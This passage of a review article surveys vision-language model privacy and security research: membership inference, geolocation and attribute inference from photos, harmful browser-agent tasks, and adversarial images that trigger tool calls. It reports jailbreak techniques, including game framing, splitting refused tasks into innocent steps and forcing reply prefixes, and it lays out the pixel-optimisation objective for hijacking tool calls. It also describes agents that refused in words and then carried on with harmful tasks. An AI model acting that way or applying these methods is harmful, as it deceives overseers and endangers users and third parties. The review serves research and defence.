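- The reference test requires a set of known non-members. It checks whether the model's answers are significantly closer to the training answers for the suspected set than for this one.
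- The target-only test requires just the suspected set, which the tester runs at a low and a high temperature. A larger loss of accuracy suggests membership.
- The image-only test does without the original questions and answers. The tester asks for ten descriptions of each image, and close agreement among them suggests membership.

All four tests use only the text that the model returns. With the shadow-model test on LLaVA, five samples were enough for an accuracy above 80%, and ten for 90%. MiniGPT-4, which learned far fewer parameters during this stage, needed 40 samples to reach 88.5%. In the reference test on LLaVA, sets of 20 reasoning questions gave an AUC of about 0.93, against 0.72 for sets of 20 detailed image descriptions. A capable model describes most pictures well whether or not it was trained on them, so descriptions reveal less.

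Random splitting makes these results fairly trustworthy, but a real tester would have trouble reproducing the conditions. Hu and colleagues suggest using material posted after a model's release as the known non-members. This material may differ from the suspected set in age as well as membership, and they acknowledge not studying the effect of mismatched sets.

### Guessing what a black patch hides

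Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) test memory more directly in *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing*, using a method similar to the covered-answer experiments on scanned documents. They cover an object in a photograph with a black patch and ask the model to choose the missing object from a list. If the patch lies on a table, the choices might be a cup, a plate and a bowl. They also show the model the picture in greyscale and ask for an object's original colour.

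The surroundings can reveal the answer, so the method tries to filter out easy questions. Another language model rates how plausible each alternative is, given a description of the masked scene. If the alternatives are implausible, a model could find the right answer by elimination, so the question gets a lower rank. The final score is the share of correct answers over repeated attempts.

The test is cheap and requires one image and about 17 text answers. Yin and colleagues say testing 1,000 images on Claude 3.7 costs about one cent, but their own price per query works out to about one cent per image, or about $10 in total.

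It is also weak on single images. On photographs from VL-MIA, the AUC was 0.598 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.573 for LLaMA Adapter v2 and 0.544 for MiniGPT-4. Averaging over sets of 30 images raised these figures to 0.942, 0.829 and 0.698.

The researchers also tested three commercial models and obtained 0.566 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.572 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.561 for Claude 3. They used 100 presumed members and 100 presumed non-members, so the standard error for random guessing is about 0.04, and all three results are less than two standard errors above chance.

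The membership labels are doubtful as well. The study treats Flickr photographs uploaded before 1 July 2024 as members, although nobody outside the companies knows which of them the models trained on. It also lists training cut-offs between August 2023 and early 2024, so those uploaded in the last months before that date cannot have been in the training data.

The method suits ordinary photographs with distinct objects. Yin and colleagues expect it to work less well on medical scans and documents, which are among the images people most want to keep private.

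### Comparing one caption with its image

*Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only one image and one description of it from the target model. CLIP turns the image and the description into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity, which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. The idea is that a model describes memorized images more accurately and in finer detail.

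The results look much better than those of the earlier tests. On VL-MIA's photographs, the AUC was 0.821 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.812 for LLaMA Adapter v2 and 0.773 for MiniGPT-4. On 200 of the same photographs, it was 0.736 for GPT-4 and 0.738 for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude returned no token probabilities, and GPT-4 returned only the 20 highest at each step. When Li and colleagues filled in the rest of GPT-4's with equal values, twelve of the thirteen older tests had an AUC below 0.5.

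Hu and colleagues had previously adapted an older attack that also measures the similarity between an image and the model's text, and found it entirely ineffective on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. They reasoned that modern models describe images equally well whether or not they were trained on them. The two studies tested different stages of training and processed the scores differently, so the earlier failure does not refute the later result. But they also chose their non-members differently, which could explain much of the difference in results.

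### When the non-members are ten years younger

VL-MIA's Flickr set takes its members from MS COCO, a collection of photographs uploaded to Flickr before 2014. Its non-members are Flickr photographs from 2024 or later, which the tested models cannot have seen. Cameras, subjects and habits changed over that decade, so a test might tell old photographs from new ones without detecting whether a model trained on them.

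In *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on 300 of the benchmark's pictures and tested it on the other 300. The classifier never received any output from a vision-language model, so it could not detect memorisation, yet its AUC was 0.991. The older photographs contained more natural scenes and wildlife, and the newer ones more man-made objects. Merely counting the objects in each picture gave an AUC of about 0.820, almost the same as the 0.821 that Li and colleagues later reported for LLaVA-1.5 on this benchmark. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that the LLaVA-1.5 result can be explained without memorisation.

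The benchmark's other image set replaces the recent photographs with pictures that DALL-E, an image generator, made from the members' captions. These pictures show the same subjects as the members but have different textures, and a simple classifier based on fine texture separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.996.

A classifier could detect a difference in style that did not affect the membership tests. To check, Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on two groups of member pictures, one group from each image set. A test of memory should have scored about 0.5, but one token-probability test scored 0.848 on LLaVA-1.5, and 0.799 when all the pictures were non-members.

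They then built fair comparisons by drawing both groups at random from the training and test portions of the same dataset. They measured the match with a ratio,

distance between the two groups / distance between two random halves of one group,

computed from both the content and the texture of the images, with the larger value as the result. A ratio near 1 means that the groups are about as similar as random samples of the same collection. It was 2.10 for the Flickr benchmark and 0.97 for the matched COCO photographs. On the matched photographs, the membership tests scored between 0.45 and 0.57 across four open models.

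The next table compares single-image AUCs from several papers, so small differences mean little. Yin and colleagues used DAM, a captioning model with disclosed training data, for their own matched comparison.

| Test | What the tester sees | LLaVA-1.5, Flickr benchmark | Matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best test using token probabilities | Token probabilities | 0.723 | 0.543 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.743 on DAM |
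| Image-only test of Hu and colleagues | Ten descriptions | 0.587 | 0.505 to 0.533 on three models, 0.502 on DAM |
| Masked objects, Yin and colleagues | About 17 answers | 0.598 | 0.584 on DAM |
| Caption and image, Li and colleagues | One description | 0.821 | No score |
| Image classifier of Zhu and colleagues | Nothing from the model | 0.991 | 0.490 |

Of the researchers who have responded to the objection, Yin and colleagues went furthest, by drawing 200 members and 200 non-members of DAM's training data from the same collection. Their score of 0.584 is low but probably above chance. DAM also recovered hidden content most often in regions that its training data had labelled, less often elsewhere in training images, and least often in unseen images, as we would expect if it had memorised training data. However, DAM may be unusually easy to test because it learned from detailed labels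 of individual regions.

Li and colleagues used three differently sized versions of the Flickr benchmark and no matched set. They showed that the score survives blurring, compression and moderate cropping, but this doesn't resolve the objection, because a blurred photograph from 2012 still shows what people photographed in 2012. They also write that the known non-members used to set the threshold need not follow the distribution of the training data, but the findings of Zhu and colleagues suggest that they must.

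A newer test, *DistractMIA* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2026), adds a distracting element to the image and measures whether the model's repeated descriptions stay with the original content. The researchers expect the descriptions to stay closer to that content for images from the training data. The test doesn't require masking objects, but it also tunes its settings on a reference set, so the choice of that set matters.

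Averaging over many images reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a difference in age, which affects every image in a set and becomes clearer as the set grows. The AUC of 0.942 that Yin and colleagues obtained on 30 Flickr images may therefore reflect the images' age, the model's memory of them, or both.

### Why the fair scores are so low

Better analysis of the outputs might not help much. Zhu and colleagues gave their classifiers full access to the models' internal activations, which an outside tester would not have, and most still scored below 0.65. They also estimated the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on these activations. Their estimates, which they call optimistic, were mostly between 20% and 30%.

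They offer three explanations. Recent models often train on each image only once. Developers often replace the original captions with new ones, so the tester doesn't know what text the model learned. And large differences in the quality and complexity of images hide the small effect of membership.

Changing these conditions made the tests work better:

- After ten passes of fine-tuning on chart and document images, the AUC for LLaVA-1.5 rose to between 0.61 and 0.65.
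- With the exact training text, it reached 0.75 to 0.79 after only three passes.
- Averaging over as many as 100 matched images also improved the results markedly.

A company that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own records is therefore more exposed than one that trains once on billions of web images. An artist with a large portfolio also has a better chance of detecting its use in training than someone with a single photograph.

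### What a positive result means when members are rare

Benchmarks usually contain equal numbers of members and non-members. A large collection that someone searches for training images may have very different proportions, which changes how likely a positive result is to be correct.

Suppose a test detects 60% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members, and one in every 100 candidates is a member. Among 10,000 candidates, it will flag 60 of the 100 members and 990 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 60 of the 1,050 positive results, or about 6%, are right. In general, if π is the share of members, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the share of positive results that are right is

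πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the same test would be right 86% of the time.

The threshold that Li and colleagues propose makes this problem worse. They set it at the average score of known non-members, so roughly half of non-members will exceed it. On LLaVA-1.5, it detected 90.3% of members and, by their figures, flagged 50.6% of non-members. They report that 64% of positive results were right, but if one candidate in 100 were a member, the figure would be under 2%. A stricter threshold that flags 5% of non-members detects 33.7% of members, and with the same one member in 100, about 6% of positive results would be right.

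If one candidate picture in 100 was in the training data, a positive result is right at least half the time only if the test's true positive rate is at least 99 times its false positive rate. Other evidence can raise the starting probability. If a photographer already has good reason to think that a company copied her website, a positive result for one of her pictures is much more likely to be right than one for a randomly chosen picture. Repeating the test on the same model and picture adds little, because an unusual picture that gives a wrong result once will probably do so again.

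### Extraction from production models

A weak membership signal does not rule out extraction, because an average over many images can hide a few that the model has memorized well. Zhu and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision with pages from DocVQA, and no test of the model's outputs had an AUC above 0.58. Pinto and colleagues had already used smaller models to recover answers that were covered up on pages from the same dataset. Hu and colleagues observe that attacks on text models extract private information effectively only for worst-case samples. Such attacks are therefore of limited use as a general test of membership, but they can still reveal some people's private data.

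The risk is well established for production text models. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered verbatim training text from ChatGPT, including people's contact details. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 version of that work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, when they warn that vision-language models may leak personal data. But that paper is about language models and does not show that an image can be recovered.

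As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a case of extracting a private photograph or scanned document from the training data of a production vision-language model. The results for GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 concern only whether a given item was in the training data, and these models are now several generations old.

It would be hard to prove that a vision-language model had leaked a training image. A model that answers in text cannot return the photograph itself, and a plausible description of someone's living room may be a guess. A long serial number from a scanned contract would be better evidence, if it appeared nowhere in the question or on the open web. The person checking would also need the original document, which usually only its owner or the model's developer has. The lack of a published case is therefore weak evidence that these models keep their training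 images private.

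## Tests in which the user openly asks for the harm

A model can reveal where someone lives by reasoning from the buildings, plants and signs in a photograph of their street. It can do this without having memorised anything about the person, even if the photograph was taken that morning.

In these tests, the attacker is the ordinary user, who asks for a location, a personal detail or a harmful action. No outsider has planted instructions, so nobody has hijacked the model, and if the model does not refuse, there is no jailbreak either. The harm falls on someone else, such as the owner of a photographed home or the recipient of a threatening email from an agent.

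### Personal details from pictures of rooms

Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind. They collected pictures from Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms, and chose mostly ones without people in them. They labelled whatever they could work out about each poster, with no time limit and with web searches allowed, and dropped any label that conflicted with the poster's last 100 comments. This left 554 labels in eight categories, including age, sex, income and place of residence. One picture shows a football team's logo hanging in a dormitory room, and GPT-4V names the team's home state as the occupant's likely home.

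GPT-4V matched 77.6% of the labels. It did best on sex (94.5%) and worst on income (46.3%). It scored 87.0% on place of residence, but that includes answers that got only the country right. When the label gave a city or state and the answer had to match it, accuracy was 58.4%.

The dataset contains only details that careful people had already inferred, so it cannot show whether GPT-4V notices more than they do. GPT-4V processed the whole dataset in five minutes for $12, whereas the labelling took about 40 hours and cost about $1,400 at the researchers' pay rates.

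The 77.6% accuracy also depends on a jailbreak. When the researchers asked plainly, GPT-4V refused 54.5% of the questions and got 20.6% right. Presenting the task as a game cut refusals to 1.2% and raised accuracy to 76.0%, and further changes to the prompt brought accuracy to 77.6%. CogAgent-VQA, an open model with few safeguards, scored 66.4% with a simpler prompt, so someone who ran that model would not need a jailbreak.

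Tests on single pictures probably understate the risk to people who often post photos. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) combines clues from many of a person's photos and reports clearly better inferences, including about abstract traits such as health and psychology. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) likewise calls privacy loss compositional, because details that reveal little separately can add up to a profile.

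### How precisely a model can place a photograph

Location is easier to score than income because a photograph has a true position and the error can be measured as a distance. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs with iPhones in six parts of California and kept the phones' coordinates. Some photographs show an identifiable person in a public place, some a private home, and some both. The researchers asked each model where the picture was taken and requested an address.

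The comparison group was 268 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of working out locations from pictures. The last column of the table uses a threshold from California's privacy law, which defines geolocation data as precise if it places someone within 1,850 feet (564 metres).

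| Who guessed | Images answered | Median error on answered images | Within 564 m, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 9.5% | 1.0 km | 3.3% |

GPT-4o had the smallest error distances, but it answered only about one image in eight, and those may have been the easy ones. People answered almost every image. The last column is the fairest comparison because it counts an unanswered image as a miss. By that measure, eight of the 13 model versions did better than the non-experts, including GPT-4o, which did so narrowly. The study did not test skilled people, who can work out where a picture was taken without AI. Luo and colleagues modelled one group of their pictures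 on a 2019 case in Japan, in which a stalker found a singer's address from a reflection in her eyes.

The researchers also combine the answer rate and the errors in a single score, which they call GLARE. Apart from a small term for the act of answering, it is

100 × V × log₂(A / (π × median error × mean error)),

where V is the share of images answered and A is the land area of the Earth. The expression π × median error × mean error gives a rough area that someone would still have to search, and each halving of that area adds one bit of information. It comes to about 16,400 square kilometres for the non-experts and 154 for GPT-5, a reduction by a factor of about 100. The published scores of 1,310 and 1,634 "bits" are 100 times too large to be actual bits, because the formula multiplies everything by 100.

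Accuracy was lowest for the images that posed the greatest privacy risk. The share of images placed within 564 metres was 11.1 percentage points lower for private homes than for people in public places, and another 2.8 points lower for images showing both a person and a private home. Homes in quiet streets offer fewer distinctive clues than city centres.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, tested newer models on 525 outdoor photographs from six world regions. They removed famous landmarks and anything that stated the location directly. Gemini-3-Flash located 25.7% of the pictures to within 1 km and 58.5% to within 25 km. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 17.0% and 48.4%. Each attempt cost between 12 and 17 cents. Both models are smaller, cheaper alternatives to their developers' flagships, so stronger models may do better.

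These results are not evidence of progress since Luo and colleagues' study, because the pictures, prompts and distance thresholds all differ. A circle with a radius of 1 km also covers about three square kilometres, which in a city can hold thousands of homes, so a stalker would usually need more information to find the right one.

### Telling inference from recall

A model could identify a location correctly from the visible clues or from a training example that showed the same place. The difference matters for defence because deleting a photograph from the training data, or adding noise during training, does not stop a model from inferring the location of a picture that was not in its training data.

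Testers can rule out recall by using pictures that no model can have trained on. Luo and colleagues took their own photographs, so inference is the likely explanation for their results. But they then published the collection, and later models may have trained on it. Shi and colleagues got 479 of their 525 pictures from public datasets, including 97 from Luo and colleagues, and the other 46 from members of their own research group, so their overall accuracy may include some recall.

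Using new photographs does not completely rule out the possibility that a model recognises a place from its training data. The model may have trained on someone else's picture of the same house, for instance from a street-mapping service.

Another approach is to change the clues in the image, as Pinto and colleagues did when they covered answers on scanned pages. If a model can no longer find a location after an edit, its answer probably depended on what the edit removed. Shi and colleagues altered small details in their photographs without changing the general scene. The number of photographs that Gemini-3-Flash placed within 1 km of the true location fell from 135 to 20. This suggests that most of the precise answers came from visible details, although an edit could also stop a model from recognising a picture it had memorised.

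A firmer test is to change the clues and see whether the answer changes to match. Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced a code visible in screenshots and found that the model typed the new one. With a photograph, the equivalent result would be that the model changes its guess to the place the edited details suggest.

### Names and contact details

Identity differs from location because nothing in a stranger's face reveals their name. A model can name the person only if it memorised the face, finds a match with a search tool or reads the name in the picture. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the third case in *Beyond Output Suppression*, using 5,000 images they made by combining a face from a public dataset with invented personal details, such as a name, an address and a phone number. Reading such text is an ordinary skill for a model, so the experiment measures whether it discloses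 the details rather than whether it can recognise people.

The researchers used several existing methods to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision to withhold these details, and most of the methods appeared to work under normal questioning. But almost all of them stopped working when the researchers forced the reply to begin with the first few tokens the original model would have produced. The training had made a refusal the most likely reply, but the models could still read the details and complete a sentence that contained them. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can control the start of its replies in this way.

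### What protection costs

Finding where a picture was taken and describing what it shows both have many legitimate uses. Journalists check whether a video was filmed in the place named in its caption, and blind people ask models to read their letters and street signs aloud. Luo and colleagues also mention navigation and augmented reality. A stalker may send the same picture and question as a journalist, and the model usually cannot check who is asking.

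A refusal rule therefore affects both. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the Claude models gave usable addresses for between 9% and 24% of the images, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 85%. Some of the missing answers were replies in the wrong format rather than refusals, but much of the gap probably reflects caution, which would make the product less useful to an honest user.

When Luo and colleagues reworded the request, GPT-4o answered 74% of the images it had previously left unanswered, and placed 11.6% of them within 564 metres of the correct location. Models instructed to protect privacy refused harmless questions and still answered some risky ones. Llama Guard 4, a separate model that screens inputs for harmful content, consistently rated the images and questions as safe, which is unsurprising because a street and a question about its location contain nothing offensive.

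Removing a model's ability to infer private attributes is harder still. Tömekçe and colleagues found that models ranked in almost the same order on this task as on MMMU, a general test of visual understanding and reasoning. The skills overlap so much that suppressing this ability may damage the model's general visual understanding and reasoning.

Cao and colleagues try to limit this damage. They train the model to represent a picture with personal details internally much as it represents the same picture without them, and use a second set of images to help preserve its reading of other text. They report much less leakage when they set the start of the reply in advance, and competitive scores on general benchmarks. But a model that cannot perceive names or addresses also cannot read an envelope to its blind owner, and general benchmarks would hardly reflect that loss.

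People can also protect a picture before they post it. Luo and colleagues found that models could still use other clues after the obvious ones were blurred. Random noise helped only when it was strong enough to spoil the picture. Noise designed to make the models refuse worked better, but it also made them worse at reading text and answering other questions about the image.

Shi and colleagues instead replace a few revealing details so that the picture appears to come from a different, similar-looking place. With Gemini-3-Flash choosing the edits, their method produced these results:

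| Attacking model | Within 1 km, original pictures | Within 1 km, edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% | 3.8% |

The median error rose from tens of kilometres to more than 1,000. The researchers also tried adaptive attacks, in which the model offered several candidate places or discarded clues that conflicted with the others. These recovered some accuracy, but precise answers were still much rarer than with the original pictures.

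The edited pictures look much like the originals, and the researchers report high similarity scores. However, the edits make the pictures false. This may not matter in a holiday snapshot, but it would make a photograph useless as evidence or news and could mislead a journalist who tries to verify it. The owner must also edit a picture before posting it, so the method does not protect pictures that are already online or that someone else took.

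### When chat refusals do not carry over to a browser

In the photograph tests, many models had no firm rule against answering. Tests of agents instead use requests that the same models usually refuse in chat, to check whether they still refuse when they can act. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, concludes that safety training often fails to transfer once a model has tools, memory and autonomy. As evidence it cites, among other studies, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test called BrowserART.

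BrowserART contains 100 harmful tasks. In 47, the agent has to write and spread harmful content, for example by emailing it. The other 53 involve harmful actions, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account. Kumar and colleagues gave each task to a model as a chat request and then to a browser agent running on the same model. They used imitation websites for most tasks. With no trick in the wording, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent.

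They then had people rewrite the requests that each agent had refused. These rewrites are jailbreaks, and comparing the two columns shows how much of the harm required one:

| Model behind the agent | Attempted when asked directly | Attempted after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 25% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 24% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 70% |
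| o1-preview | 13% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10% | 73% |

The familiar comparison of 12% with 74% is the most extreme case. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 were the models whose safeguards weakened least in the browser, so giving a model tools does not inevitably cause this failure. Almost all the risk for Llama 3.1 came from jailbreaking, while most of the risk for GPT-4o was present without it.

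Kumar and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the gap between agents and chatbots. Because agents read much longer inputs, the researchers placed a web page of about 25,000 tokens in front of the chat requests. Only Gemini became noticeably more compliant. The researchers also gave the models the browser versions of the tasks along with dummy tools, such as one for sending email, and the models still refused about as often as in chat. The browser tasks had to be worded more specifically, but this result makes it unlikely that the wording explains the gap.

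The remaining possibility is the combination of the two. The researchers hypothesize that safety training uses mostly short conversations and contains few examples of an agent partway through a task, with a page in front of it and a history of earlier actions. They could not inspect the commercial models' training data. In *Why are web AI agents more vulnerable than standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared agents with chat models component by component. They also point to the agent's design, including what developers embed in the system prompt and the agent's repeated observation of pages over many steps.

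Some agents apologised, said they could not help and then carried on with the task. In chat, the model usually produces nothing more after it refuses, but an agent's software carries out whatever action the model writes next, so a refusal prevents harm only if the run also stops.

The agents in BrowserART read web pages as structured text rather than screenshots, so the results concern the language model more than its vision. The test also counts attempts. GPT-4o judged most cases, and the researchers found some errors in both directions.

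### Refusing, failing and succeeding

Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) also measured completion in *SafeArena*, using models that can process images. They wrote 250 harmful tasks for four imitation websites, including a forum and an online shop, and paired each with a harmless task that needed similar skills. Like the openly requested tasks in AgentDojo, the harmless tasks help to distinguish restraint from lack of ability.

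Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64.0% of the harmful tasks, GPT-4o 31.4% and Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model, only 0.7%. Refusal rates alone can be misleading, because a model may also fail at tasks it doesn't refuse. Llama-3.2-90B refused just 11.4% but completed few tasks, harmful or not, so most of the protection came from its lack of ability.

The paper gives two completion rates for GPT-4o, 34.7% and 22.8%, which seem to come from different measurements. The lower rate equals 57 of the 250 tasks and matches the automatic checks of the websites. The higher rate does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 250, but it equals 52 of the 150 that the researchers wrote without a model's help, and it fits the scores from a language model used as a judge. The judge may have accepted results that the automatic checks missed, since these look for exact outcomes. It may also have been too lenient,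 since human reviewers found that Qwen2-VL-72B completed 22.2% of the hand-written tasks, compared with 27.3% according to the judge.

Tur and colleagues also took 49 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused and gave each one to it again as a series of innocent-looking steps. It carried out all 49, after an average of 1.26 tries. This is a jailbreak, but the model receives only ordinary requests to open a page or press a button, so a defence would have to check the whole sequence rather than each step.

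All the models in these two studies date from 2024, so the percentages should not be taken as estimates for current agents. *Broken Gates* (2026), a more recent but narrower study, asked commercial browser agents to log in to websites protected by CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep automated programs out. Each agent had 20 attempts at each defence, and the researchers checked the final page themselves instead of trusting the agent's report. Manus got past none of the defences. Comet, an AI browser, declined every attempt under its safety policy. Counting only successful logins would make the two look equally safe, but only Comet's result is known to come from a rule. Two other products in the test, Browser-Use and Skyvern, advertise their own systems for solving CAPTCHAs, which Comet's developer forbids.

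## Optimised images that trigger tool calls or leak a conversation

An optimised image can make an assistant act against its own user. Suppose someone asks an assistant to describe a beach photograph she found online. The assistant describes the beach correctly, then writes a tool call that deletes her email, and the software runs the call without displaying it. Someone with access to the model's weights had adjusted the photograph's pixels until the model wrote that call, without adding any written instructions to the image.

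Since 2023, researchers have made such optimised images for open models, whose weights anyone can download. It is less clear how well the images work in conditions their makers did not prepare for, particularly on commercial models with secret weights.

### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

Gradients suit pixels better than text because they predict only the effect of very small changes. No token lies halfway between "beach" and "boat", so the gradient is a poor guide to which replacement will help. A pixel's colour value usually has 256 levels, and a one-level step is small enough for the gradient to predict its effect well.

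In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023) used gradients to optimise a single image that led MiniGPT-4 to follow harmful instructions it usually refused. Triggering a tool call is harder, because the software runs a call only if its format is right, whereas a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

For a tool call, the attacker looks for pixel changes δ that will

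minimise Σₜ −log P(y | x + δ, t), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

As before, δ is the change to the original picture x, and y is the output the attacker wants. Both x and δ are lists of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, and the values of x lie between 0 and 1.

- The sum covers many sample requests t, because the attacker does not know what the user will ask.
- P is the probability that the model produces y. It is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones are already in place.
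- −log P is the loss, which is zero when the model is certain to produce y.
- ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any one number. With ε = 8/255, each colour value can move by at most 8 of its 255 steps, which people seldom notice.

An attacker who controls only part of a screen also sets δᵢ to zero everywhere else. The attack depends on the objective. For example, optimising for long outputs produces images that raise the cost of running a model.

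### How small changes add up

A much simplified model shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose the model computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and the odds of the attacker's output are eˢ. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let every weight w be either 0.001 or −0.001.

Changing one input by 8/255, or about 0.03, moves the score by only 0.00003. But the attacker can raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way. The total shift is

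150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7,

which multiplies the odds by about 112. An output that had a probability of 1% now has a probability of 53%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect on the score is 0.001 × 8/255 × √150,528, or about 0.012, which changes the odds by about 1%. The attacker therefore needs the gradient, which in this example is the list of weights.

Real models are nonlinear. The effect of each pixel depends on the others, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient after every step, and the search can get stuck. A pixel that is already white cannot become brighter. A tool call also has many tokens that must all be right. If each of 50 tokens had a probability of 99%, a model that samples its tokens at random would produce the complete call only about 60% of the time. The example also has one fixed input and no user request, whereas a real attack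 has to work with requests the attacker has never seen.

### The first attacks on tools

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, attacked LLaMA Adapter, an early open vision-language model, using full access to its weights. They optimised images to make the model write the attacker's tool call while keeping its visible answer normal and the image almost unchanged in appearance.

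They tried five goals on three pictures, then tested the resulting pictures on questions they had not used in the optimisation. The table gives the range across the three pictures. An answer counts only if it contains exactly the intended call.

| Attacker's goal | Questions about the picture | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 90–98% | 55–78% |
| Send a short email | 92–100% | 58–69% |
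| Send a longer email with a link | 0–100% | 0–56% |
| Book a ticket | 0–44% | 0–9% |
| Leak the conversation | 0–10% | 0–8% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of about 98%, which matches only the better results on the three easier goals. That rate counts calls in the correct format, even if their contents are wrong. With one picture, the model wrote the longer email in the correct format for 86% of the questions about the picture but never got its contents exactly right. The software would still have run those calls, with the wrong text or recipient.

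Fu and colleagues reported the best of three optimisation runs because runs that differed only in their random starting point ranged from almost perfect to useless. An attacker would also keep the best image, but the reported figures overstate what a single run achieves.

Leaking the conversation was hardest because the model has to copy the user's words into a web address and encode them correctly, so the output is different each time. The call to delete email is the same whatever the user says.

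The visible answers stayed fairly natural. Graduate students judged 77% of the answers to questions unrelated to the picture to be natural and reasonable with the attack, and 86% without it. For questions about the picture, the figures were 37% and 48%. But when GPT-4 was asked to find the odd one out among one attacked answer and three normal ones, it chose the attacked answer 69% of the time for unrelated questions and 83% for questions about the picture. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A user who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with, so they could still miss the attack.

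Fu and colleagues point out that their attack does not violate safety alignment, because tool use is expected behaviour. To recognise the attack, the software would have to determine whether the user wanted her email deleted.

### Leaking the whole conversation

Bailey, Ong and colleagues had much more success with leaks in *Image Hijacks* (2024, first released in 2023). They attacked a version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model, again with access to its weights. They optimised an image to make the model write a tool call that would email the user's words to the attacker, then tested it on 1,000 instructions not used in the optimisation.

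They also varied how much of the picture the attacker could change. For comparison, they optimised images that made the model produce one fixed sentence:

| What the attacker may change | Fixed sentence | Leaked conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, no limit | 100% | 100% |
| Whole picture, up to 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| Whole picture, up to 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| Whole picture, up to 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
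| Whole picture, up to 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| Square in a fixed place, 20% of the area | 100% | 92% |
| Square in a fixed place, 7% of the area | 95% | 4% |
| Square in a random place, 80% of the area | 99% | 36% |
| Square in a random place, 51% of the area | 98% | 0% |

The leak rate is higher at 4/255 than at 8/255, although the looser limit permits every change that the tighter one does. The search found a better image under the tighter limit, another sign that this kind of optimisation gives uneven results.

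Bailey and colleagues report that each of their four attack types succeeded at least 80% of the time in its best setting. Besides triggering tool calls and leaking conversations, the attacks overrode the model's safety training and made it assert a false fact. The false-fact attack succeeded 85% of the time with no limit on the pixel changes, but only 5% of the time with a limit of 8/255.

The study also supports the claim that images are easier to optimise than text, and their advantage was greatest where the output had to be exact. The strongest text method available, which adds a string of optimised tokens to the user's request, produced the fixed sentence in 13.5% of tests and never leaked the conversation. It did much better at jailbreaking, where it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 92% for the best images.

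Several differences could explain why Bailey and colleagues leaked conversations so much more often than Fu and colleagues. The call used by Bailey and colleagues did not require the model to encode the text for a web address. It also replaced the model's normal reply, which Fu and colleagues tried to preserve, and a user who got no answer might notice that something was wrong. The models also differed, so it is unclear from the two studies which difference mattered most.

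### Patches on an agent's screen

Both of these studies gave the image directly to the model. A computer-use agent works from screenshots, and an attacker usually controls only a small part of each one. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) therefore optimised patches covering about one-seventh of the screen. They placed a patch either in the middle of a desktop background or in the first post on a social media page.

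The researchers used the Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment, with agents built on Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of open models. In these agents, a screen parser first finds buttons, text and pictures, draws numbered boxes around them and describes them in words. The software then shrinks the marked screenshot to the size the model accepts. The attacker can compute gradients through the model but not through the parser, so the researchers ran the parser first and then optimised the marked screenshot. They also checked that their changes did not cause the parser to draw boxes on the patch.

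The researchers designed each patch to make the agent output one of two complete programs. One would fill up the computer's memory, and the other would open a pornographic website. Because the programs were complete, the agent did not have to work out how to do the harm.

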